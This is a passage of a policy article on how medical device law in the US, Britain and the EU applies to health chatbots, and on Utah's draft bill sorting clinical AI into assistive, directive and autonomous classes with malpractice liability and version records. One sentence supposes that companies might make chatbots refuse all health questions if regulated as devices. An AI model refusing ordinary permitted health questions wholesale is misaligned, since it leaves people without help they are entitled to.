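Most of this testing is voluntary unless the law treats a chatbot as a medical device. In the US, Britain and the EU, that depends mainly on what the maker intends the product to do. US law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and Microsoft's disclaimer rules out those purposes in almost the same words. Such disclaimers may therefore help keep a product from being regulated as a device, as well as limit lawsuits. They aren't decisive, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also consider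 how a company designs and advertises a product.

US law exempts some software that helps make clinical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals who can check the basis for its recommendations. Software that tells patients directly what to do about their symptoms doesn't qualify. The FDA also takes a relaxed approach to low-risk general wellness products, such as apps that encourage exercise or better sleep, but advice about a symptom like chest tightness doesn't fit that category. The agency revised its guidance on both clinical decision software and wellness products in January 2026, the month OpenAI and Anthropic launched their health features.

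In 2023, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency wrote that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but probably is one if the developer adapts or directs it towards medical purposes. A product with "Health" in its name that reads blood results seems closer to the second case. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

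EU law classifies medical software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa, which requires an outside body to assess it. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and to III, the highest, if it could cause death. A chatbot sold for deciding whether chest pain needs an ambulance could well fall into class III. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules for some software. OpenAI did not initially offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain. It gave no reason, but medical software rules or privacy law could explain the decision.

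Under these rules, a company that openly claims its symptom checker can triage patients has to meet the standards for a medical device. But a company whose general-purpose chatbot answers the same question from far more people may not have to, as long as it makes no such claim. If regulators instead treated every chatbot as a medical device, companies might make their chatbots refuse all health questions, and people would go back to searching the web, which may be no safer.

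### Utah's draft bill

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI act without a doctor, and it is now writing rules for it. Its Office of AI Policy can adjust how existing rules apply to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period (*Frequently Asked Questions*). Under one of these arrangements, the company Doctronic is testing AI that renews prescriptions. In April 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board called for AI prescription renewals to be suspended until the state had reviewed their safety and legality. The consumer group Public Citizen backed the board in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). The state still kept expanding the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

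On 24 November, the office published a draft bill for the 2027 session, which Nonalgorithmic describes in detail. It divides clinical AI into three classes:

| Class | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but a licensed provider makes every decision |
| Directive | Acts before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review |

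The second and third classes could operate only under a supervised agreement with the state. Under the draft's definition of meaningful review, a licensed provider must assess each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and must have the power to change or reject it. Checking a sample of outputs would not count, nor would review by a clinician with too many cases to judge each one properly.

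Under the draft, whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review would count as a healthcare provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of several controllers, including the developer. No agreement with the state could waive that liability.

It is less clear what this would mean for someone using ChatGPT at home. No clinician reviews the answer before the user reads it, so the case for placing this use in the third class depends on whether the answer amounts to a diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI and a patient's lawyer would presumably dispute that, with OpenAI citing its disclaimer and the lawyer citing the chat. The office is still asking for comments, and the legislature could change the wording or reject the bill.

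Some of the draft's requirements for hospitals would also be useful for consumer chatbots. A hospital would have to record which version of each AI tool is running, which patients it is for and who is told when it fails. Someone who asked ChatGPT about chest pain in March and again in June may have received answers from two different models, and a doctor trying to work out what went wrong would need to know which model gave which answer.
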